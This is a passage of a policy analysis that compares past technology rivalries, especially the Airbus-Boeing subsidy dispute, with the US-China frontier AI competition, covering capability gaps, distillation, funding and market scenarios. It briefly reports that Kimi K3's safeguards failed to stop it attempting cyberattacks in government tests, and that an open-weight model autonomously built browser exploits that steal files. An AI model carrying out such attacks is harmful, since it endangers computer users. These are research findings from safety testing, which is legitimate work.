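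The agreement capped the benefits from indirect support at 3 percent of the national industry's yearly civil aircraft sales, or 4 percent of any one firm's. At 1993 revenues, the 3 percent cap would have allowed about $760 million a year in the United States and $200 million in Europe.

The two sides disagreed about what they had traded. American officials said they had accepted past European subsidies and dropped their broad GATT complaint in return for limits on new launch aid. European officials emphasised the limits on American research money. According to GAO, the economist Laura Tyson thought Airbus's success was a major reason for the deal, because by 1992 the company needed much less government help.

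### Why the limits did not hold

The agreement counted research as a subsidy only if it produced an "identifiable reduction" in the cost of large airliners, and the effects of research are rarely that easy to trace. In March 1993 the Europeans estimated that the United States might have exceeded the cap during 1992, but in July the Americans reported no identifiable benefits. European Voice later reported a European complaint that this made a mockery of the deal.

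Launch aid was easier to count, but the Americans couldn't fully check it either. The agreement barred European governments from improving the terms of their old loans but didn't require them to disclose those terms, so American officials had nothing to compare later terms with.

The agreement also had no independent arbiter. The two sides had to meet at least twice a year and try to settle any dispute within three months, after which they could only keep talking or abandon the agreement. The audit office warned in 1994 that the agreement's long-term survival was uncertain. Flight International also criticized its vague definition of indirect support and its lack of enforcement. In 1997, when Boeing was buying McDonnell Douglas, the Europeans asked to change the agreement and the Americans refused.

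Disagreement about newer rules made the dispute worse. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, had general rules on subsidies and a formal court-like procedure. When Airbus planned the giant aircraft that became the A380, governments were to provide 30 percent of its $12 billion development cost, according to FlightGlobal. That was within the 1992 limit, but Washington argued that the loans also had to comply with the WTO's rules. FlightGlobal considered those rules tougher, while Airbus' *EU US Agreement on Large Civil Aircraft 1992* (2021) describes the 1992 terms as significantly stricter. The 1992 agreement set more precise limits, but a loan that met them could still break a general WTO rule against harming a competitor.

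### The withdrawal of 2004 and the tariffs

By the early 2000s Airbus was delivering more aircraft than Boeing. Boeing was developing the 7E7, later renamed the 787, and did not want Airbus to use launch aid for a competing jet. In 2004 its chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, and the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, pressed Europe to stop providing the aid, FlightGlobal reported. Later that year the United States left the 1992 agreement and took its complaint to the WTO. The US government disagreed with the European Commission, which called the withdrawal invalid on the grounds that the United States had neither given a year's notice nor shown that Europe had broken the terms, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Trade Agreements Negotiations and Compliance.

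The European Union (EU) filed a case over aid to Boeing in 2005. The two cases became the longest dispute in the WTO's history, and both ended with permission to retaliate. EUbusiness' *EU, US move to end Boeing-Airbus trade dispute* (2021) gives the results:

| | American tariffs on European goods | European tariffs on American goods |
|---|---|---|
| Began | October 2019 | November 2020 |
| Value of goods | $7.5 billion | $4 billion |
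| Rate on aircraft | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Rate on other goods | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Other goods affected | Wine, cheese, machinery | Nuts, tobacco, tractors |
| Duties paid | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

Importers paid these duties to their own governments, so American wine merchants and European tractor buyers, who had no part in the dispute, bore much of the immediate cost. Both governments also set a lower rate on aircraft, the subject of the dispute, than on the other goods they taxed.

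### The truce of 2021

In March 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for four months, and on June 15 they announced a longer truce. The US Trade Representative's office published the truce's eight principles (USTR, 2021), which are mostly statements of what each side "intends" to do.

| Subject | What each side intended | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Money to develop or produce airliners | Provide it on market terms | Who decides what a market lender would charge |
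| Research money | Award it openly and share the results if the government paid for everything | Results of jointly funded research, and whatever the law keeps secret |
| Other aid to one company | Give none that harms the other side | How to measure the harm |
| Tariffs | Suspend them for five years | What happens afterwards |
| Existing subsidies | Keep discussing them | How to settle them |
| State-backed makers elsewhere | Investigate and respond together | Which measures to take |

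The promise of market terms was potentially stricter than the 1992 percentages. A loan at a government's own borrowing rate would probably break the promise whatever its size, because private companies usually pay more to borrow. But an outsider can check a percentage more easily than a market rate, especially when no bank has offered to make the loan. AirInsight reported Boeing as saying that the deal committed the EU "to address launch aid", though the text of the deal doesn't mention launch aid.

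The research principle applied to both sides, but their promise to publish results covered only projects that the government paid for in full. This left a large gap, because companies often share the cost of a project with the government. The principles on finance and research also covered "all levels of government", so American states could not offer support that the federal government had promised to withhold.

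Suspending the tariffs gave both sides a reason to keep to the deal, since either could restore them, but it left the dispute unresolved. A working group was to meet at least every six months, but it had no power to decide who was right. Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, welcomed the deal in 2021 but acknowledged that it was not a final solution, according to EU Reporter.

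### Did China bring the two sides together?

An annex to the truce covers "non-market economies", mainly China. The two sides agreed to share information about foreign subsidies and coordinate their screening of investments from such countries. They also agreed to examine cases where a government tells its airlines what to buy, or makes a planemaker build a factory locally in return for orders. The trade representative, Katherine Tai, presented this cooperation against China as one of the deal's main achievements.

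The timing suggests that China was not the main cause of the 2021 truce. COMAC, China's state-owned planemaker, was founded in 2008 and first flew its C919, a competitor to the A320 and 737, in 2017. The United States still imposed its tariffs in 2019, and the European Union imposed its own in 2020. COMAC did not deliver a C919 to an airline until December 2022, so in 2021 the threat was still mostly in the future.

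Having rivals in common had not held the earlier agreement together. In 1992 the two sides regarded Japan, Russia and China as likely competitors, and they promised to try to bring other countries under the same limits. Those countries saw no advantage in accepting them. European officials blamed the United States for blocking progress, while American planemakers were content with the broader subsidy rules that became part of the WTO. The United States left the agreement in 2004.

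Other changes explain the timing better. By late 2020 both sides had won the right to retaliate, so neither could expect an easy victory. Their importers had paid $3.3 billion in duties. The new American president, Joe Biden, wanted better relations with allies, and the four-month suspension created a deadline. China probably made the compromise easier to defend at home and gave the negotiators something to agree on, but it didn't settle the dispute over launch aid, which returned as soon as the five years were up.

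### The loan of 2026

The truce was due to expire on July 11, 2026. In June, Lange warned that a new fight could damage the wider trade deal that President Trump and the EU had struck in 2025 (Corlin, 2026, *Senior MEP fears Airbus-Boeing dispute could reignite EU-US tensions*). The Trump administration had said it would decide in July whether to act on the aircraft cases. EU member states voted to keep their tariffs on $4 billion of American goods suspended (Harici, *EU member states vote to extend suspension of US retaliatory tariffs*), but they were still negotiating the length of the extension (ch-aviation, *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft parts*).

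That same summer the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, promised Airbus up to €3 billion for research in commercial and military aviation, and signed the first €1 billion immediately (EIB, 2026). The bank's president, Nadia Calviño, presented the loan as a sign that Europe was "moving in the right direction" (Euronews, *Airbus loan shows Europe reclaiming strategic autonomy, EIB chief says*, 2026). In July Boeing asked the American government to press for details. Some observers suspected that Airbus would use the money for a new jet.

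On October 26 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the loan risked violating the 2021 truce. Greer called it the bank's largest loan ever, and his office had received no details, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*. An EU spokesperson replied the next day that the loan was "fully in line" with the truce, and that it supported a broad research programme and was not launch aid for a particular aircraft. The Commission promised to provide all necessary information, as Agence France-Presse reported in Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). Airbus and the bank also said that the loan was on market terms, according to Brémont (2026), in *prêt européen Airbus, Washington menace la trêve*.

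The European reply answers only part of the complaint. Even if the money is for research and not for one aircraft, the loan could still be cheaper than a commercial one. Greer could not show that it was, because nobody had given the American side its terms. The 1992 agreement required governments to disclose the size of their support for a new airliner, the expected return and the repayment period. The 2021 principles do not list specific figures to disclose, so the two sides were arguing about a market rate without shared figures.

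Rogelberg writes that the truce was extended in July, but the decision cited for this concerns a separate set of European tariffs, from 2025 (European Commission, *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States*, 2026). As of late October, neither side had restored its aircraft tariffs.

### Why the dispute stays limited

Europe will not let Airbus fail. Marc Busch, a Georgetown University specialist in trade diplomacy, pointed out that the company provides 135,000 European jobs. The United States has similar reasons to protect Boeing, its only remaining maker of large airliners. Subsidy cases can change each company's financing costs, but neither government can expect to drive the other's company out of business.

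Airlines need both companies because there are only two big planemakers, and an airline that loses access to one has to accept the other's prices and delivery dates. Parts makers also want to sell to both. General Electric, for example, makes engines for Boeing and Airbus jets, many of them through a joint company with Safran of France. A government that seriously damaged the foreign planemaker would therefore hurt firms at home.

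The governments are also allies with much other trade to protect. This usually encourages compromise, but it also gives them more ways to escalate. Rogelberg writes that if the dispute brought down the wider 2025 trade deal, American tariffs on European goods could rise from 15 to 30 percent, and Europe could retaliate against more than $100 billion of American goods. That would be roughly nine times the trade affected by the aircraft tariffs of 2019 and 2020.

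## What ended the seven rivalries, and how frontier AI compares

Of the seven rivalries, only the dispute over Airbus and Boeing has never really ended. In five of the other six, the prize lost much of its value, and in the remaining one, the Soviet state collapsed. The table compares all seven by whether the prize lost value, whether the funders could stop, whether each side could see the other's work, and whether the loser could accept losing.

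| Rivalry | Did the prize lose value? | Could the funders stop? | Could each side see the other's work? | Could the loser accept losing? | Main exit | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Yes, other chips became more profitable | Most American firms did in 1985; Japanese firms kept investing | Mostly | Yes | Market shift | South Korea, then China, became the rival |
| Soviet computers | No | Not while the Soviet state lasted | Soviet work only partly | No, but it had no choice | Collapse | Washington now restricts chip sales to China |
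| Vector supercomputers | Yes, parallel machines became cheaper | Most customers could | Mostly | Yes, Cray agreed to sell NEC's machines | Market shift | China became the rival |
| Fifth Generation | Yes, ordinary chips overtook the special machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Market shift | China became the rival |
| Moon race | Yes, after the first landing | The United States could; the Soviets stopped years later | Soviet work hardly at all | Only by denying that it had raced | Closest to a market shift | A shared station, then a new race with China |
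| Supersonic airliners | Yes, cheap seats sold better | Congress could; Britain feared a lawsuit | Mostly | Yes | Market shift | No new contest between governments so far |
| Airbus and Boeing | No | No | Only partly | No | None | The dispute returned in 2004 and 2026 |

Most of the rivalries ended because the prize lost value, which let funders stop and meant that losing did little harm. This is partly true by definition, since a market shift makes the old prize less valuable. The more informative finding is that governments rarely noticed in time. Washington and Tokyo fought over memory chips shortly before growth moved to microprocessors, and Western governments funded responses to Japan's logic machines while ordinary chips were overtaking those machines.

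Being able to see a rival's work had less effect on whether a contest ended than on what the two sides could agree on afterwards. Japan's Fifth Generation project was open to visitors and the Soviet Moon programme was secret, yet both contests ended. As for later agreements, American and Soviet engineers could inspect a docking ring together, whereas American officials still can't see the terms of Airbus's loans.

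The answers in the table also tend to be correlated, so they provide less independent evidence than the table's size suggests. For example, when something has lost its value, a legislature can more easily stop paying for it, and voters can more easily forgive that decision.

### What the agreements did

No agreement ended any of these rivalries while both sides still badly wanted the prize. The chip agreements of 1991 and 1996, the deal between Cray and NEC, and the Apollo-Soyuz flight all came after the prize had lost much of its value. The United States and Japan signed the 1986 chip agreement before that happened, and it soon led to tariffs. In the aircraft dispute, where the prize kept its value, three agreements in 42 years only paused the conflict.

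Agreements still made a considerable difference. The chip agreements probably helped foreign firms sell more in Japan, and the space station partnership has continued despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Agreements may also have prevented some rivalries, as the Concorde treaty may have done between Britain and France, but the seven cases are poor evidence of this because they include only rivalries that started.

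### Allies, adversaries and new rivals

Being allies affected how governments conducted their disputes more than how long the disputes lasted. The dispute between the governments behind Airbus and Boeing has lasted longer than the Moon race, although most of them belong to the same military alliance. But allies kept trading with each other and retaliated only mildly. Their companies could also settle disputes themselves, as Cray and NEC did, which no Soviet computer factory could have done with IBM.

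An alliance can also give one side leverage. Japan, which relied on American protection, accepted terms on chips that a Soviet government would have refused. China does not rely on the United States for protection.

Only the aircraft dispute resumed between the same rivals. More often a new country took the loser's place, and in chips, supercomputers, AI and lunar exploration that country is now China. Most of these endings therefore stopped the competition only between a particular pair of rivals. The American government still wanted to lead in the technology, or wanted to again within a generation.

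### Larger studies of how rivalries end

Political scientists have studied much larger samples of a different kind of rivalry, in which two states repeatedly threaten or fight each other. One widely used dataset, by D. Scott Bennett, requires five military disputes over 25 years about connected issues. The American rivalry with the Soviet Union easily qualifies, but the trade disputes with Japan and Europe don't.

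Bennett's *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* (1996) examined rivalries between 1816 and 1988 and found that they were more likely to end when an outside power threatened the rivals and when the issue between them mattered less. Neither the balance of power between the two states nor a war between them made a difference. The seven technology rivalries fit the finding about less important issues well, but not the one about outside threats. The United States and Japan faced the Soviet Union together throughout the 1980s, when their quarrel over chips was at its worst.

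A second study by Bennett, *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), tested several explanations at once on 63 rivalries. The most likely reasons rivalries ended were domestic politics and the importance of the issue. Congress's vote against the Boeing 2707 is a good example of domestic politics. Rivalries also became more likely to end the longer they had lasted. The aircraft dispute hasn't followed that pattern, though one case can't disprove a statistical tendency.

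Others stress sudden shocks. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz borrow the idea of "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, in which abrupt change interrupts long periods of stability. Earlier statistical work by Goertz and Diehl found that large political shocks, such as world wars, civil wars and the birth of new states, were a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries to begin and end. The Soviet collapse, a shock of this size, ended the contest in computers and made the shared station possible. The market shifts, such as airlines choosing the Boeing 747 over Concorde, didn't need a political shock. Bennett's 1998 study also found that the results for shocks depended on how researchers defined them.

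A shock may not be enough to end a rivalry either. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, argues that a government changes course only after failing both abroad and at home, because the combined failures weaken its hawks. Egypt and Syria both changed policy after losing the 1967 war, but only Egypt made peace with Israel. By 1992 Russia had failed both abroad and at home, and it joined the American space station programme in 1993.

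These studies disagree about which rivalries to count. Cox notes that there are between 34 and 290, depending on the definition, and only 23 appear in all six of the datasets that one group of scholars compared. Many researchers treat a long period without military disputes as the end of a rivalry, but Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, argues that this usually gives the wrong date because it ignores whether the states have settled their differences. Studying rivalries has not made their endings easy to foresee, either. Ganguly, Rasler and Thompson (2013), in *How Rivalries End*, recall that the end of the Cold War surprised many, if not all, observers.

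### The frontier AI developers and the gap between them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead frontier AI in the United States. In China, dozens of companies build competitive models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks having so many developers makes China stronger, because the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two failed. But the developers also have to split scarce computing power.

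Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by how many months ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own set. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay that criticises American strategy, gives a lower estimate. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports the lowest, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks China has caught up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to grow.

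| Date | Chinese models | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | The best at each date | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Spring 2026 | Frontier models in general | 2 to 3 months | Graylin |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | A couple of weeks | Flanders-China |
| November 2026 | Chinese models in general (forecast) | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

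These estimates vary partly because the same gap in ability can mean a longer or shorter lag in months. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model 8 points behind would be about seven months behind. Yet Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed by 8 points but only four months. The leading models must have been improving faster than usual.

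Percentages are even harder to interpret, because if all the best models score near the top of a test, a difference of 3 percent can hide a large difference in what they can do. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's June estimate of 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

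The gap also depends on the task. In July, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models of the time at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That same month, British and American government testers found it much weaker at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

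Chinese developers are probably a few months behind overall and further behind on the hardest tasks, and the gap may now be growing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model and that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses access to computing power abroad. One cause is a new American export rule that took effect on November 19.

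### Who pays, and what each side can see

Private companies pay for most of the American AI effort, on a scale none of the seven rivalries approached. Graylin puts American technology firms' planned capital spending on AI, much of it for computing power, at more than $800 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Congress paid for the American side of the Moon race and could stop it by cutting the funding. Shareholders and lenders can end the AI build-out that way, but Congress can't. A company has little reason to stop alone, because its American competitors would take its customers long before a Chinese one did.

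Chinese developers have much less money than American ones. Transformer reports that Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government can also direct its developers more easily. It requires companies to get approval before buying certain Nvidia chips and has pushed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips. But it has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state determined to build the most advanced AI first would probably do.

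The United States and China can easily test each other's finished models. Many Chinese developers publish their models, along with papers on how they made them, and American companies sell access to theirs. Work in progress is harder to see. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before they became famous in January 2025.

The purpose of the work is even harder to see. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that governments fear a technology more when they can't tell its civilian uses from its military ones. How easily they can tell depends on the country as well as the technology. As Beijing tied private firms and civilian research more closely to the state and the army, Washington found it harder to approve sales to one Chinese buyer and refuse another, and moved towards restrictions on the whole country.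 Kot acknowledges that the argument rests on a single case, but it explains why more openness about the models themselves might not reassure anyone.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Americans who describe an AI race usually have in mind a decisive lead, one so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in every area, spread among policymakers in Washington: that it was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. If all three are true, coming second is intolerable and neither side can risk slowing down.

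Transformer traces much of this to companies that stood to benefit. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". There is strong evidence that companies used the idea, but that doesn't show the idea is false.

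Other critics think the United States and China want different things. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously, as something to explore. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Official plans are also weak evidence of what a government would do if AGI seemed close, particularly a government without enough chips to pursue it. The Trump administration has no single goal either. One of its advisers, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent, while David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology.

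Graylin doubts that a decisive lead is possible. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and in 2025 the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month. Armies are also slow to adopt new models. The Pentagon can take more than a year to approve one for its most sensitive work, by which time a rival may have something similar. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, also argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. But these examples come from a period when people did most of the work of improving AI, so they are weaker evidence about a period when AI does much of it.

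Graylin also thinks Washington has misread the incentives by treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a hare if he doubts the other will help. Cooperating is therefore best for both if each trusts the other. In Graylin's view, the United States is hunting the stag, which is superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to use. The comparison works only if one country can't catch the stag alone. People who believe in a decisive lead dispute that.

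According to Hatz, most scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI has uses throughout the economy. Some prefer "technology race". The two governments' spending and trade restrictions are enough to make it a technology rivalry. The dispute about the two countries' goals matters more than the name for how the rivalry might end. If Washington wants the most advanced AI and Beijing wants the most widely used, both could get most of what they want.

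### Where AI differs from the earlier prizes

AI is useful almost everywhere, while memory chips, vector machines and supersonic airliners each did one job. Those rivalries cooled when something else did it more cheaply or customers wanted something different. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, which never lost their value in this way. A particular kind of AI model could still lose its importance, as memory chips did within electronics.

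AI may also speed up its own development. Japanese chipmakers' costs fell as they gained practice, but a good memory chip didn't help to design the next one. If the best model makes its owner's researchers much faster, a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing. Chinese developers get some of this help too, because they can use American models. Even so, the possibility of a growing lead makes it much harder for a government to accept second place than it was in any of the earlier rivalries.

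A follower can also copy software quickly. Soviet engineers needed seven or eight years to reproduce an IBM computer, but an AI developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, as soon as it has access to that model. American companies copy too. Cursor, for example, built a programming model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. American companies' defences against distillation have now helped delay Z.ai's next model.

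This makes the gap in months a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those that China could produce by itself and those that come from American models, smuggled chips or espionage. A follower that depends heavily on copying would slow when the leader did, but one with strong capabilities of its own would catch up.

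An accident might also harm the winner. The Soviet N1 rocket's failures did not harm the United States, but a dangerous AI model could cause damage in any country, whoever built it. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that downloadable models with hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. Competition can increase this danger. In a model of technology races that Hatz describes, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety spending can backfire by encouraging them to release immature systems sooner.

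## Could a change in the market end the AI competition?

Market shifts ended four of the seven earlier rivalries, and the Moon race ended in much the same way. The frontier AI competition could also end this way if models became cheap and interchangeable, if they stopped improving, if investors stopped paying for them, or if the public refused to live near the data centres that train and run them. The last two would be market shifts only if they happened in both countries, because a country that still had money and public support would still have something to gain by winning.

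### Models become a commodity

A product becomes a commodity when customers no longer care who made it. Sellers then compete on price, as DRAM makers did, until the price falls close to the cost of producing one more unit. For an AI model, that is the cost of the computing power needed to answer one more question. A price that low leaves nothing to cover the cost of training the model. The profit goes to whoever sells something scarcer, such as chips, electricity or applications that are hard for customers to leave. A government might then care less about who trains the best model.

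Open-weight models push the market in this direction, because a developer that publishes its model gives up most of its power to charge for it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trail closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by four months, roughly the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that companies increasingly send complex work to frontier models and adapt cheap open-weight models for routine tasks. Customers also like open-weight models because nobody can take them away, whereas an American export control order in June 2026 shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 for all users within days of its launch.

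Some closed models are getting cheaper too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs less to run than Fable 5 and does better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

But prices for the best models have not collapsed. Even a free model needs hardware to run on, and the investor Tunguz calculated in 2026 that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Customers at the top of the market pay a good deal for fewer mistakes. *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE* (Shrout, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on business tasks the day after its launch. The model made 42 percent fewer errors than Opus 5, with errors weighted by importance, but each task it got right cost $2.46, more than with any other model that beat the test's baseline.

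The four-month estimate of the lag may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that even on the benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35.

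It is less clear whether governments would lose interest in AI if it became a cheap product. Washington could stop worrying about memory chips because the main thing at stake was an industry, but a model that can break into computers matters to a government whether or not anyone profits from it. In hacking, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

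Software makers often publish a security fix before it has reached all their users. An attacker can study the fix, identify the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did this without human help. It broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by building web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome. Attacks this cheap earn a model's developer very little, but they give every government a reason to want a model that finds the flaws first.

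If profits moved from models to chips or machinery, the rivalry would probably move with them. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Rhodium Group expects China to compete hardest in wireless networks, connected devices and robots. It notes that China controls many of the raw materials, magnets and batteries these products need. Beijing wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach more than 70 percent of its economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, although Rhodium Group considers these targets vague.

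Cheap models could end the competition only if the best model gave its government no important capability that a rival couldn't soon get by downloading an open-weight model. Open-weight models could still be six months behind, as long as that lag no longer mattered to armies and intelligence agencies as well as to customers.

### Progress disappoints

Developers pay for larger training runs because they expect better models. If larger runs stopped producing them, followers would catch up within months and being first would be worth little. Governments might then lose patience, as they did with the Fifth Generation project and its Western counterparts.

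Progress in 2025 and 2026 gives little support to this idea. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. This beat the previous record of 169 by about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

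Bogaart and colleagues note that the score is above the earlier trend, but caution that it is "just one data point". About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). A similar score from a second company makes a fluke less likely.

Hardware could still cause a slowdown. The computing power of the AI chips added worldwide each year grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If better models depend on more computing power, this slower growth should eventually slow progress, though the index has not shown a slowdown so far.

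Progress could also stall in some kinds of work and continue in others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. AI has done much better in mathematics, where answers are easier to check. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. A lasting weakness in open-ended work would limit what AI could do for a government, since most decisions in a ministry or an army have no answer that anyone can check quickly.

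Kapoor and colleagues, however, expect models to keep improving quickly rather than plateau. They think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how quickly models improve. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to test drugs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned that readers who adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

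Slow adoption would give governments a better reason to ease the rivalry than a plateau would. If hospitals and factories need years to make good use of a new model, a lead of a few months matters little, and a government could come second without much harm. Ding's history of iron and machine tools supports this conclusion.

Some uses depend much less on slow-moving institutions. The attack on Firefox needed one model and about $1,000, and nobody had to approve it. A developer can also use its best model to speed up its own research without persuading anyone outside the company. Governments that fear a decisive lead worry about exactly these uses, so slow adoption in hospitals may not reassure them.

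To end the competition, a plateau would have to last long enough for officials in both countries to stop expecting another jump, which could take years. GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but neither government stopped competing, and Epoch AI's record was rising again well within two years. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme went on for a decade despite its disappointing results.

### The money runs out

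Frontier developers need money long before their models earn it back. Investors and lenders provide much of it, and they may stop if they begin to doubt the returns. Falling share prices also make it harder to raise money, because a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Linford puts the loss for the Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance, at about $1.8 trillion. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections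 would slow data centre construction. A major index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

Yet two weeks after the November fall, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price (Linford, *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*, 2026). They dropped below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026).

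The sale raised about 40 times as much as Z.ai has ever raised. But Graylin estimates that American technology firms plan to spend more than $800 billion a year, and $81 billion would cover only about five weeks of that. Investors would have to keep providing money on this scale, or the companies would have to earn it.

A crash would hurt some developers more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on outside money, while Google can pay for much of its AI work from advertising profits. If the owners of finished data centres went bankrupt, creditors would sell the centres, probably cheaply, and the buyers could go on training models.

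Governments might step in as well. *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) reports that President Trump said in November that the most advanced AI must remain in American hands. A president who believed that would have a strong reason to rescue a failing laboratory or buy its computers. But the government could not easily replace private investors at their present scale, because planned private spending is more than 400 times what the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024.

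A severe crash would most likely leave a smaller contest in which each government supports one or two developers. That contest might be easier to end than the present one in one respect, because Congress could refuse to fund a public programme, as it did with the Boeing 2707. But a state-funded programme would be more openly directed against China, and its supporters would cite Chinese progress whenever Congress considered cutting it.

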